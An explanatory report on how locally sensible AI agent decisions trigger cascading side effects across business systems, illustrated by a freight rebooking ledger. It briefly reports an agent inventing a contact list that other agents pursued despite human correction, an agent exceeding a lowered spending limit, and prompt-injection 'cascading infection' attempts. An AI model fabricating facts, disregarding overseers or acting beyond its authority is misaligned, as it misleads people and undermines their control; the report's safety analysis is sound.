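# Cascading side effects of AI agents that make locally sensible decisions in connected systems

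## What it means for an agent's sensible decision to have cascading side effects

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions in other software to reach a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to text with more text. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions, write code and handle routine requests such as password resets. Some of this work changes records that other systems depend on. For instance, an agent can pick a good new route for a delayed shipment and in doing so alter staff rosters, compliance filings, prices and contracts that nobody asked it to touch. These unrequested changes are side effects, and they cascade when they set off further changes.

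Such cases are hard for safety work because there may be no broken part to find. Engineers investigating a failure usually look for a wrong output, an intruder or a badly written instruction. Here, the agent's decision may be right for its task and each system may react as its owners set it up to, but the sequence of reactions causes harm.

### How an agent acts on a company's software

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. It acts through tools, which are functions in other software that the agent may call, such as looking up an order, booking a carrier or changing a delivery date. The harness, a layer of ordinary software around the model, turns the model's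 text into the actual call and turns the result back into text, called the tool response. The tool response usually shows only whether the action went through.

An agent therefore knows the company only through the records it has requested and the responses it has received. The company's software also holds trigger rules (vendors also call them workflows or business rules), which make a system act by itself when a record changes. For example, transport software may have a rule that sends a new arrival time to the warehouse whenever a shipment changes carrier. Warehouse software may then move the unloading slot and its shift, payroll software may add a night supplement to that shift, and finance software may book the extra cost. Nobody decides on these changes when they happen. People in each department wrote the rules earlier for their own department's purposes.

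*World of Workflows* (2026) introduces a test environment with over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, built on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for running company workflows. In such systems, a single user action can set off several updates across dependent tables. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) points out that each customer of a business platform configures its own rules and revises them over time, so the same action can have different effects in two installations of the same product. For example, changing a delivery date may have no further effect at one company but cause an invoice to be reissued at another. The term "connected systems" refers to systems linked by rules like these, often with different owners.

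For now, chains probably run from an agent into trigger rules more often than from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups about the market in mid-2026. They mostly found agents that help staff internally and narrow customer-facing agents under strict guardrails. They had yet to see organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions, though they expect efficiency gains to push firms that way.

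### Definitions and a simple formula

A decision is locally sensible if it is reasonable given the agent's assigned goal and the information the agent could see when it decided. This judgment does not depend on the outcome, so a sensible decision can still turn out badly.

A side effect is a change that an agent's action causes but that isn't part of the agent's assigned goal. Side effects can be harmless, and what counts as one depends on the goal. If a manager tells a scheduling agent to cut transport costs, a resulting rise in warehouse overtime is a side effect. But overtime becomes part of the goal if the manager also tells the agent to keep it under forty hours.

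A cascade is a chain in which one side effect sets off another decision or trigger rule, which has side effects of its own. A single side effect, however large, is not a cascade if no decision or rule reacts to it.

Some notation makes the relation between these terms clearer. Let g stand for the variables in the agent's goal, such as cost and arrival time, and i for the information the agent could see. Let o₁ to oₙ stand for variables that belong to other people: a shift plan, a customs filing, a customer's price. The function u gives the value of the goal variables, and E[ ] is the expected value, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. The agent then picks

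chosen action = the a that maximises E[ u(g) | a, i ]

while the total effect of an action, compared with doing nothing, is

T(a) = E[ u(g) | a ] + E[ v₁(o₁) + … + vₙ(oₙ) | a ]

where each v gives the value of a variable to whoever owns it. Suppose action A is worth 500 to the goal and costs other departments 700, while action B is worth 450 and costs them nothing. The agent picks A, because 500 is more than 450. The company as a whole loses 200 by A and would have gained 450 by B.

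These expressions differ in two ways. The agent's goal leaves out the v terms, and its information is limited to i, whereas the total effect depends on facts spread across the whole company. Fixing only one of these is not enough. An agent that knows the payroll rules perfectly will still ignore overtime if its goal gives overtime no weight. An agent told to consider every department cannot do so if it can't see their records.

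In a cascade, some of the changes in the second expression cause others. The action changes o₁ directly, but o₂ changes only because some rule r responds to o₁, so o₂ = r(o₁), and o₃ may depend on o₂ in the same way. The sum on the right can therefore have many terms even if the agent changes only one record.

The formula is an idealisation, since language-model agents do not calculate expected values in this way; they produce a plan in text and act on it. Adding up the v terms also assumes that a missed legal filing and an hour of overtime can be measured on one scale, which people may reasonably dispute. The formula still defines "sensible" and "total", so people can debate the weights explicitly.

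### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

An effect is unintended if nobody was aiming for it, unforeseen if nobody predicted it before the action, and unforeseeable if nobody could have predicted it with the information and effort that were reasonable at the time. People often use these words interchangeably when something has gone wrong.

All side effects in the sense above fall outside the agent's goal, but many unintended effects are foreseen. A dispatcher who accepts a late arrival, for example, may know that it means overtime and regret it. An effect can also be unforeseen even though someone could have foreseen it. We need evidence to determine how many side effects are unforeseen, and how many of those nobody could have foreseen.

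The answer also depends on whose foresight counts. A payroll clerk may know a rule that the transport department has never heard of. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* notes that business platforms often expose their rules in configuration files that software can inspect. In those cases, anyone who read the file could have foreseen an effect that the agent did not foresee.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a running record of hidden rules, describes how an action's hidden effect may become visible only several steps later, when the state of the system contradicts expectations. The agent must then work out which earlier action caused the effect and whether it reflects a stable rule or a one-off event. An effect that was unforeseeable the first time can be foreseeable the second time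 if a person or system has recorded it.

### Errors, attacks, wrong goals and ordinary externalities

Several other problems cause similar-looking chains of trouble. The most common is a false output that other agents accept as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

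False content can also build up slowly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an older model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. In both cases, correcting a false statement early enough would have stopped the damage. But in a cascade from a locally sensible decision, every message can be true, as are the messages that the shipment will arrive at two in the morning and that the night supplement is due.

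In an attack, someone intends the harm. Reid and colleagues use the term cascading infection for malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent, and cite a count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Filters and permission checks are reasonable defences against these attacks because the instructions should not be there. They do little against a cascade in which every command is authorised and every rule is legitimate.

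When a goal is wrongly specified, the agent follows its instructions, but the instructions are mistaken. For example, a buyer might authorise a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 when they meant $10,000, and the agent might then spend $15,000. A goal is wrongly specified if the person who set it would withdraw it on reading it again. In the freight case the manager would not, because the company does want the goods to arrive on time at low cost. Moving some v terms into u would improve the goal and remove part of the problem, but not all of it. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents may together produce disastrous outcomes even when they are capable, faithfully serve the people behind them, and have very similar objectives.

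Economists call a harm that falls on someone outside a decision an externality, so every harmful side effect on another owner's variables is one. It becomes a cascade when another part of the system reacts to it and causes further effects. In a case from Reid and colleagues, a team of agents shares a daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its task, so the credits run out well before the reset and all the agents stall. This loss is real and familiar, but it isn't a cascade because it triggers nothing further. It would have become one if the empty pool had caused a purchasing rule to buy more credits at the emergency rate, and that purchase had frozen another department's budget.

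### Testing the definitions on hard cases

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a well-known hypothetical example of an agent's costly mistake. A user who is not in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The paper uses the example to show that several parties could have prevented the loss: the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the assistant's operator could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of payments, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.

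This example shows bad judgement, not a locally sensible decision or a cascade as defined above. The ingredients were for sale nearby, and Shavit and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent should assume by default that users would rather it did not spend their money. The lost fare is a side effect, since the user never asked to spend it, but it does not have to trigger anything else to cause the full harm.

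Suppose instead that the assistant buys the right ingredients from a local shop at a fair price. The payment takes the user's account below a minimum, so a rule at the bank rejects that evening's rent transfer, and the landlord's software then adds a late fee. The decision was sensible for the task if the assistant could not see the balance, and the harm came through the two reactions that followed.

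That last condition matters a lot because it covers everything the agent could see, including what it didn't look at. An agent that had access to the balance and did not look has made an ordinary error of its own. A workable standard is that a record counts as visible if the agent had permission to read it, reading it took little effort compared with what was at stake, and something in the task pointed towards it. Reid and colleagues continue the story of the $20,000 limit in a way that tests this standard. The negotiation with the seller lasts several days, and partway through, the buyer discovers the slip and lowers the limit to $10,000 in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit.

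The purchase looks correct judged by the agent's own file, but a single lookup would have found the right figure, and a commitment of that size is an obvious reason to check. If the agent had a tool for that check, the decision was not locally sensible, whatever followed from it. If its designers gave it no such tool, the decision was sensible given what the agent could see, and the fault lies in the design. In both cases there is a fault to repair, and the consequences should be classed with those of errors.

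By contrast, an agent may check and receive an outdated answer. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* describes a transfer of a company asset that looks entirely plausible but violates policy because a hidden change has altered the asset's priority. A correctly written check can still give the wrong result if the state it receives is outdated. The agent here did what could reasonably be expected of it, so its decision counts as sensible.

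Some cases fall between these two. No clerk would read 4,000 business rules before changing one date, and it would be odd to demand this of an agent in every case. But software reads quickly, so an agent could reasonably look up the few rules attached to the table it is about to change. As models become cheaper to run, more records will count as visible, and some decisions now considered sensible will come to be seen as careless.

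Sensible decisions by several agents can also add up to harm without cascading. *EAIR* (2026), which presents a toolkit for inspecting risks that arise between agents in company workflows, describes several agents that issue payments. Each payment is within the issuing agent's own approval limit, but together they exceed the organisation's cap on compensation. Because no payment causes another, this is an accumulation and not a cascade, unless exceeding the cap triggers something else. A running total would catch these payments, but it can miss a cascade that does its damage in records the total doesn't include.

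### Where existing taxonomies place the problem

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, a security list from the software foundation OWASP, is the narrowest of the published classifications on this point. Its entry on Cascading Failures (ASI08) describes a single fault, such as an invented fact, malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory, that spreads across agents and grows into wider harm. The entry does not obviously cover a chain that begins with a correct decision.

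Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction under a similar name. Their "cascading reliability failures" include only cases that begin with one agent's error, which the next agent accepts as valid input. The Australian report covers harm without error under other headings. "Diffuse causation" is harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, which the report treats as a problem of attribution, that is, of finding out who was responsible. It treats the exhausted pool of credits as a failure in managing shared resources. A further category, destabilising dynamics, covers many agents that respond to the same signal at once and so disrupt the market or system they share.

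Hammond and colleagues sort the field differently, into three ways groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that contribute to these failures. Sensible decisions with bad joint results fit under two of the factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics. On network effects, they say that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. *EAIR* goes further. It defines risk by the properties that an organisation's workflow must preserve, and a set of valid actions can violate such a property.

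The more serious omission is the single-agent case. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Reid and colleagues consider only failures between two or more agents, and say that an erroneous output in a single-agent system produces an isolated error. This claim is hard to reconcile with a platform where one action triggers updates across several tables. Both frameworks leave out a lone agent whose correct change triggers transport, warehouse, payroll and finance rules, although most companies have lone agents, according to the Australian report's own account of the market.

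Research on single agents does not fully cover this case either. Hammond and colleagues point to a 2016 survey by Amodei and colleagues that lists side effects among the basic problems of AI safety. In the survey's standard example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. The damage ends there because no other system has a rule that responds to a broken vase.

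## One freight decision followed through staffing, compliance, pricing and contracts

Suppose a company's freight agent has booked ten import containers through the port of Los Angeles, bound for a warehouse in Chicago. Before the ship loads abroad, the agent finds a cheaper route through Houston, which takes longer at sea but has a much shorter road leg. It saves $900 per container, or $9,000 in total, but the goods will reach the warehouse three days later than planned. The agent's instructions allow a delay of up to five days, so it rebooks all ten.

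The company is invented, and its crew sizes, stock, freight rates, storage charges and contract terms are illustrative. The retailer's penalty and the rules on work schedules, customs filings and driving hours are real.

The agent rebooks on a Monday, day 0. A crew in Chicago was due to unload the goods on Tuesday, day 29, but will now unload them that Friday, day 32.

When it decides, the agent can see freight rates, sailing dates and the dock window. The warehouse, a separate firm, keeps the crew's roster. The procurement department keeps the contract with the Los Angeles trucking company, and the sales department keeps the delivery dates it has promised to retailers. The agent has no access to these records, so its decision is locally sensible by the standard set out earlier. That judgment is open to dispute if the transport software also held a record of how often trucking companies refuse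 loads out of Houston, because the agent should then have read it and counted on a smaller saving.

### The unloading shift

Chicago's Fair Workweek Ordinance requires large employers in seven industries, including warehouse services, to compensate workers for late changes to a posted schedule. According to a 2019 legal summary on JD Supra, the ordinance defines warehouse services as the storage of goods "for hire or compensation", so a warehouse that stores other firms' goods for a fee fits that definition. The ordinance might not cover a company's own storage building unless the company counts as a retailer or manufacturer. The example therefore assumes a fee-charging warehouse inside the city limits.

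The employer must also have at least 100 employees worldwide, at least 50 of whom qualify for protection. Since July 1, 2026, workers qualify if they earn no more than $33.85 an hour or $64,945.55 a year, according to *Does Chicago's Fair Workweek Ordinance cover manufacturing and warehouse workers?*, a guide from WorkAxle, which sells scheduling software. HR Source's *July 1 2026 Chicago Wage and Fair Workweek Changes* (2026) gives the same limits and puts the city's minimum wage at $17.05 an hour. The twelve workers in the example crew earn $22 an hour, so they all qualify.

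Employers must post each schedule at least 14 days before its first day. If they move a shift to another date or time after that deadline, they owe each affected worker one extra hour's pay. The Chicago Office of Labor Standards' *Fair Workweek Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2024) gives the example of an employer that announces on July 2 that a shift on July 19 will start at ten instead of nine. The employer owes the extra hour's pay even though the shift is 17 days away, because the schedule containing it starts on July 14, only 12 days after the announcement.

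In the freight example, the unloading week starts on day 28, so the warehouse must post that week's schedule by day 14. The cost of the new arrival date depends on when the warehouse learns of it. If the company's transport software has a trigger rule that sends the new date to the warehouse on day 1, the roster is still a draft, so the planner puts the crew on Friday and the warehouse owes nothing for the change. If the warehouse's software instead takes arrival dates only from the ocean carrier's notice, the new date arrives on day 22, a week before the original date. The scheduling software then moves a posted shift, and the warehouse owes twelve hours' pay, or $264.

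That money appears in the payroll with no link to a freight booking three weeks earlier. Rules in force since June 1, 2026, summarised in the Chicago Office of Labor Standards' *Fair Workweek Rules* (2026), require the employer to pay it by the next payday and list it separately on the wage stub. A regular supplement for night or weekend work counts towards the hourly rate.

The ordinance has fifteen exceptions, including blizzards, strikes and failures of public utilities. One frees manufacturers from the payment when events outside their control change how many workers they need. As WorkAxle points out, warehouses have no such exception, and none of the fifteen covers a carrier that fails to turn up. The warehouse can still avoid the payment by getting each worker's written agreement to the change, or by offering the Friday hours to its staff through the formal written process for additional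 shifts, since shifts accepted that way carry no extra pay. Both take staff time, and workers may decline hours that the employer adds inside the notice period.

Cancelling a shift costs much more than moving it. Workers who lose hours with less than 24 hours' notice receive at least half their pay for those hours, which comes to $1,056 for this crew on an eight-hour shift. The June 2026 revision of the city's rules removed the passage on cancelled hours, but according to WorkAxle, the city's July 2026 notice to employers still includes the requirement.

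### The customs filing

Importers must send US customs an Importer Security Filing, an electronic record describing the cargo, before a ship carrying their goods arrives. The company's customs broker has already submitted one for the Los Angeles booking. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Frequently Asked Questions Importer Security Filing (ISF) and Additional Carrier Requirements* (2023) lists the ten items in the standard filing, including the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer, the country of origin and the container's packing location. The US port of arrival is not one of them, so a broker who checks the ten items after the rebooking will find them all still correct.

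The filing also includes the number of the bill of lading, the document that the ocean carrier issues for the cargo. A new booking with a different ocean carrier produces a new bill, so the agent changed this number without ever handling it. The customs agency treats a filing as inaccurate if it does not match the bill at least 24 hours before the ship reaches its first US port. If the cargo had moved to a later ship under the same bill, the importer would have had nothing to amend.

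The filer usually has plenty of time to correct this. The agency's system sends the filer a notice when a filing has no matching bill, first on acceptance and again after 5, 20 and 30 days. The agency recommends entering the new bill number in the old filing, which keeps the filing's original date. In the version of the example with slack, the broker learns of the new booking on day 1 and amends the filing for an illustrative fee of $100. In the other version, the notices go to the broker's general inbox, and nobody at the brokerage knows about the rebooking.

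The agency may then claim $5,000 in liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a breach. The customs broker GHY's *The U.S. Importer's Guide for Importer Security Filing (ISF)* (2026) still listed that amount per violation in August 2026. For a first violation, the agency may cancel the claim in return for $1,000 to $2,000, according to *Importer Security and Carrier Filings Update*, the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the agency's guidelines. The example uses the lowest figure, $1,000.

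This assumes that one filing covers all ten containers, which the agency allows when they travel as one shipment to one importer on one voyage. If each container had its own bill and filing, the broker could make the same mistake ten times, and the claims could reach $50,000 before any reduction.

The example also assumes that the goods clear customs in Houston. Some companies send goods onward "in bond", which means the goods travel inland under customs control and clear at a second port. This makes a later correction harder, because the company needs the customs agency's permission to change the destination port, under the federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 18.5*. The agency may refuse, and its approval does not extend the time allowed for the journey.

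### Refused loads and a late truck

The agent calculated its saving from the contract rates for trucks between Houston and Chicago. Companies that ship a lot of freight keep a routing guide, a ranked list of trucking companies with agreed rates. Software offers each load to the first company on the list and moves to the next if the first refuses. If every company refuses, the load goes to the spot market, where trucking companies quote a price for the day.

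In *Dealing with Disruptions*, a summary of their master's research at MIT, Caza and Shekhar studied how well these lists work during holidays, storms and inspection campaigns. They used records from 2015 to 2021 for more than 90 shippers, covering full truckloads hauled more than 250 miles in ordinary enclosed trailers. For each event, they recorded how many offers a load needed, how often the first-ranked carrier accepted, the cost per mile and how often the whole list failed, and compared these figures with those from a six-month benchmark period in the same year.

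In tight markets, where shippers want more trucks than carriers have, shippers who offered loads to carriers beyond the fourth back-up had no success. Those loads reached the spot market later and at a higher cost. Carrier lists for low-volume routes were more likely to fail in every kind of disruption, whatever the state of the market. Lists for busy routes mostly worked, except during holidays in tight years and extreme events such as Hurricane Harvey.

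In the example, the company ships from Los Angeles every week but from Houston only a few times a year. The agent has therefore moved ten loads from a route of the kind where contract rates usually hold to one of the kind where they often fail, though the two rates look equally firm in the transport software. Caza and Shekhar studied outside disruptions rather than sudden rebookings, and they give no dollar figures, so the amounts that follow are illustrative.

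The ship unloads in Houston, and workers near the port transfer the goods to ten ordinary trailers as trucks become available. The company plans to collect everything on Wednesday, day 30, which is the last day of free storage at the terminal. If trucks are plentiful, carriers on the list take all ten loads. The trucks reach Chicago on Thursday, and the crew unloads them on Friday morning as planned.

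If the market is tight, the carriers take only four loads. The tendering software starts offering the loads on Tuesday morning and gives each carrier four hours to answer, so five refusals take twenty hours. The other six loads go to the spot market on Wednesday, and trucks come for them on Thursday. They cost $450 each above the contract rate, $2,700 in total. The terminal's billing system also charges one day's storage on the six containers at $200 each, which adds $1,200.

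Federal limits on driving hours now determine when those six trucks can arrive. According to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from FMCSA, the US truck safety agency, a driver may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. All driving must fall within 14 hours of coming on duty, and the driver must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. Drivers are also limited to 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight, so some cannot take a long trip late in their week.

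The road distance is roughly 1,100 miles, or about 20 hours of driving at 55 miles an hour. A single driver needs two duty periods, one with 11 hours of driving and one with 9. With a half-hour break in each and ten hours of rest between them, the trip takes at least 31 hours. A driver who starts at 6 a.m. on Thursday reaches Chicago at 1 p.m. on Friday at the earliest.

A queue at the loading yard can delay the trip by much more than the wait itself, because waiting uses up the driver's 14-hour window. After a wait of four and a half hours, the driver can drive for 9 hours that day and the remaining 11 the next, so the trip still fits into two duty periods. After a five-hour wait, half an hour of driving is left at the end of the second period. The driver must then rest for another ten hours, so the trucks arrive at about four on Saturday morning, ten and a half hours later than with the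 shorter wait. Drivers may be able to avoid this by counting the wait as part of a split rest period, but only if they also spend at least seven consecutive hours in the truck's sleeper berth.

In the milder case, the six trucks arrive at one on Friday afternoon. The crew was due to start at seven that morning. On Thursday, the warehouse's software receives the new arrival times and moves the whole shift to run from one until nine. WorkAxle interprets the extra pay as owed for each change, so the second move costs another $264.

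It also leaves eight of the twelve workers only nine hours of rest between the end of Friday's shift and the start of another eight-hour shift at six on Saturday morning. Chicago requires 1.25 times normal pay for any shift that begins less than ten hours after the previous day's shift ended. Employers owe this premium even if the worker consents to the shift, and none of the fifteen exceptions applies here. For the eight workers, it comes to $352. The refusals in Houston therefore raise the pay for a Saturday shift that has nothing to do with these containers.

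### Shop prices, a retailer's deadline and a promised volume

The company also sells the goods in its own online shop. A program there raises prices by 5% when the forecast shows that stock will run low before the next delivery. The forecast takes its delivery date from the transport system, so the program treats a three-day delay in transit like a real shortage. If the warehouse holds a good reserve, forecast stock stays above the limit and the price doesn't change.

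Without that reserve, the price goes from $20 to $21 for three days. Assume that the shop normally sells 200 units a day, that each unit costs it $14, and that daily sales fall to 180. The shop's daily profit rises from $1,200 to $1,260, because the higher margin outweighs the lost sales. Customers lose about $190 a day: 180 of them pay a dollar more, and the rest give up a purchase that was worth slightly more to them than the old price. Over three days the company gains $180 and its customers lose $570, so together they are $390 worse off. A manager who looked only at the shop's accounts would see an improvement. (How such programs react to one another is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

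Another part of the shipment is meant for a large retailer. Walmart measures whether its suppliers deliver on time and in full. In February 2024, SupplyChainBrain's *Walmart Easing Delivery Requirements for Suppliers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported targets of 90% for on-time delivery and 95% for delivery in full. Suppliers that miss the targets pay 3% of the cost of the goods that failed to arrive as agreed. SPS Commerce's *Walmart's OTIF Performance Metrics*, a guide from a software vendor, lists the same 95% goal. It also explains that suppliers are responsible for late deliveries when they manage the freight themselves, but only for having the goods ready on time when Walmart collects them. The 3% rate was reported in 2024, so a supplier should check it against its current agreement.

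In the example, the company manages its own freight and must deliver a $150,000 order to Walmart on Thursday, day 31. Goods unloaded on Tuesday would have made that date, but Friday is too late. If the warehouse has enough stock, staff fill the order from the shelves and the delay doesn't matter. If it has too little, and the company's on-time rate is already below 90%, Walmart's system deducts $4,500 about a month later.

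The slowest effect to appear is back in Los Angeles. To get a good rate there, the company promised a trucking firm 120 loads a quarter and agreed to pay $150 for each load it falls short. The rebooking reduces this quarter's loads from 124 to 114, so the company pays $900. If it had planned 135 loads, the firm would still have received 125 and the company would have owed nothing. The trucking firm's accounts department works out the shortfall at the end of the quarter from a count of loads, which doesn't show why any particular load is missing.

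### The ledger with slack and without

The table totals both versions. The same agent makes the same decision in each, but the versions differ in how early the warehouse and the broker learn of the change, how much stock is on the shelves, how many trucks are available, and how far the company is from its contractual limits.

| Link | Who or what reacted, and when | With slack | Without slack |
|---|---|---|---|
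| Cheaper routing | Freight agent, day 0 | +$9,000 | +$9,000 |
| Customs filing | Broker on day 1, or the customs agency around arrival | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| Unloading shift moved twice | Warehouse scheduling software, days 22 and 31 | $0 | −$528 |
| Short rest before Saturday | Warehouse payroll, next payday | $0 | −$352 |
| Six loads on the spot market | Tendering software, day 30 | $0 | −$2,700 |
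| Storage in Houston | Terminal billing system, day 31 | $0 | −$1,200 |
| Higher shop price | Repricing program, days 29 to 31 | $0 | −$390 |
| Late order | Retailer's system, about a month later | $0 | −$4,500 |
| Missed minimum volume | Trucking firm's accounts department, end of quarter | $0 | −$900 |
| **Total** | | **+$8,900** | **−$2,570** |

Almost the whole saving survives when there is slack, but without it the losses come to $11,570, which is $2,570 more than the saving. Some of these losses fall outside the transport department. The warehouse pays the $880 for the crew, at least until it passes the cost on to its client, and shoppers pay the higher prices. The department's budget includes only the spot market, storage and minimum-volume costs, so it still shows a gain of $4,200. Anyone who judged the agent by freight costs would therefore conclude that it had done well, even though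 its decision cost everyone together a net $2,570.

Some buffers matter much more than others. If carriers on the contract list had taken all ten loads, the spot premium, the storage, the second shift move and the Saturday premium would have disappeared, and the second column would end with a gain of $1,946. Enough stock in the warehouse would have prevented both the late order and the price rise, for a gain of $2,320. Earlier notice to the warehouse would have saved only the $264 for the first shift move, though it is the cheapest of these remedies and probably the first a manager would think of.

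The totals depend heavily on the invented quantities. A smaller order for the retailer would turn the loss into a gain, while a customs claim at the full $5,000 would raise the loss to $6,570. The ledger also leaves out other possible consequences. For example, the city could impose fines if the payroll software lacked Chicago's rules and the crew never received its extra pay. The ordinance, as passed in 2019, set fines of $300 to $500 per worker for each day of violation, which is at least $3,600 a day for twelve workers.

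### A human dispatcher, and hundreds of decisions a day

A human dispatcher who made the same booking would have caused the same chain of effects. The customs agency requires a matching bill number no matter who changed the booking, and Chicago's pay rules apply regardless of why a truck is late. Rebooking freight is also ordinary good practice. Caza and Shekhar themselves advise shippers to reroute shipments ahead of disruptive events.

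An experienced dispatcher might have had information the agent lacked. People who have worked with a warehouse for years often remember when it posts its rosters, and they may hear about a big order over lunch. But few dispatchers also know the customs rules, the repricing program and the carrier's minimum volume. An agent with access to all these records could check them in seconds for every booking, which no dispatcher has time to do. On a single decision, then, the agent isn't clearly worse than a dispatcher, and with access to more records it could be better.

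The clearest difference between an agent and a human dispatcher is how many decisions each makes. Trax Tech's *Managing AI Agent Risk in Logistics Operations*, a vendor's article, describes freight agents that can choose carriers, negotiate spot rates and reroute shipments without a person approving each step. It gives no figures on how often they do so. Suppose an agent makes 300 such decisions a day and a dispatcher makes ten each working day.

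The higher number would be good news if each decision could draw on slack that earlier decisions had not used up. With the totals in the table, rebooking saves money on average as long as fewer than about 78% of cases turn out like the second column. At most companies the share is far lower, so the regular savings would outweigh an occasional loss of $2,570.

But each decision uses up some of the same slack. The company has planned 135 loads in Los Angeles and promised 120, so it has 15 to spare. The first rebooking of ten containers uses ten of them at no cost. The second takes the company five loads below the minimum and costs $750, and every one after that costs $1,500, although the agent calculates the same $9,000 saving each time. The retailer's target works similarly. A supplier with 94 of every 100 orders on time can have four more late ones and still meet the target, but a fifth takes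 it below 90%. According to SupplyChainBrain, the 3% then applies to the goods in all eleven late orders, not just the last.

Frequent switching may also make it harder to get the contract rates. Caza and Shekhar found that the number of offers needed before a carrier accepted a load varied with how regular and busy its route was. An agent that moves freight to whichever port is cheapest that day makes every route less regular. If their finding applies here, carriers will refuse more of its loads, even on routes that used to be reliable.

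The delays in the example make this hard to notice in time. The first visible reaction is the change to the posted shift on day 22, and by then the dispatcher has made about 160 further decisions and the agent 6,600. The retailer's deduction comes about a month after the missed delivery, and the bill for the missed minimum comes at the end of the quarter. A dispatcher who hears complaints from the warehouse can become more careful after a few dozen bookings, but the agent will have repeated the same choice thousands of times before anyone has a reason to change its instructions. Trax Tech warns that trouble with such agents may look like a gradual drift in performance figures, which fits a loss spread over payroll, customs, sales and freight accounts in amounts each too small to investigate.

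## How effects pass from one system to the next, and when they grow

In the freight example, the same rebooking gained $8,900 when the systems around it had room to adjust and lost $2,570 when they did not. Coupling and slack explain most of that difference. Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one system forces a change in another. Slack is the spare time, stock, staff or money that absorbs a disturbance before it reaches the next system.

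How strongly one system affects another doesn't determine how quickly it does so. A wrong bill number always makes a customs filing inaccurate, but the broker has weeks to correct it. A repricing program may react at once, but it changes the price by only 5%. The sociologist Charles Perrow treated coupling and slack as opposites. *when accidents are normal*, an essay on his work, quotes a definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Considering coupling and slack separately is useful because a company can often add slack, such as another week of stock, without changing how its systems are linked.

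### The channels between systems

The simplest channel is shared data. When several systems read the same record, a change to it reaches all of them, and whoever makes the change rarely has a list of those systems.

Systems that never exchange data can still affect each other through shared capacity, such as loading docks, server time or cool air. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that began when an air-conditioning unit failed and a server overheated. A program that manages temperature put the server to sleep. The program that distributes work registered the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it hot. The two programs affected each other through temperature, which software designers rarely include in their models.

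Trigger rules can form loops as well as chains. Lambda, a service from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs. Code that writes to the same queue that triggers it will start itself again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda stops such a loop after about 16 runs, but only if the loop stays within a few supported services. It cannot detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database. AWS extended this safeguard to all its commercial regions in August 2026 (AWS, 2026). Salesforce, which sells business software, also limits triggers that set each other off to a depth of 16. These limits stop endless loops on one platform, but they would not stop the freight cascade, which crossed several companies and had far fewer than 16 steps.

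One system can affect another through bills, budgets and prices. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a test that connected Lambda to DynamoDB and then raised the load. Lambda added capacity almost instantly, but DynamoDB adjusted after a delay and rejected some requests, which Lambda then retried. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise. Its cost rose by about 20%, and the higher charges could last for hours or days because the service reduces capacity slowly. If a department pays that bill from a fixed budget, it may have to cut spending on something unrelated.

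People are usually the slowest channel and the hardest to predict. A warehouse planner who has twice had a crew waiting for late trucks may start booking an extra hour for every delivery, which makes the dock look full to the next agent looking for a slot. But people also stop cascades, as the customs broker did in the version of the freight case that had slack.

### How long a chain lasts

Suppose that each reaction sets off R further reactions on average. One initial event then leads to R reactions, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected length of the chain, counting the initial event, is

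1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives 2 events at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. At R = 1 or above, the sum is infinite. The table also gives two figures that assume the number of reactions to each event follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent random events.

| R | Expected chain length | Standard deviation | Chains that end at the initial event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 61% |
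| 0.55 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |

Raising R by 0.05 adds 0.2 events to the average chain if R starts at 0.5, but ten events if it starts at 0.9. Even a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, eight times as large, adds less than one event. Near the threshold, each generation is almost as big as the one before, so a slight increase in R affects many generations instead of only the first few.

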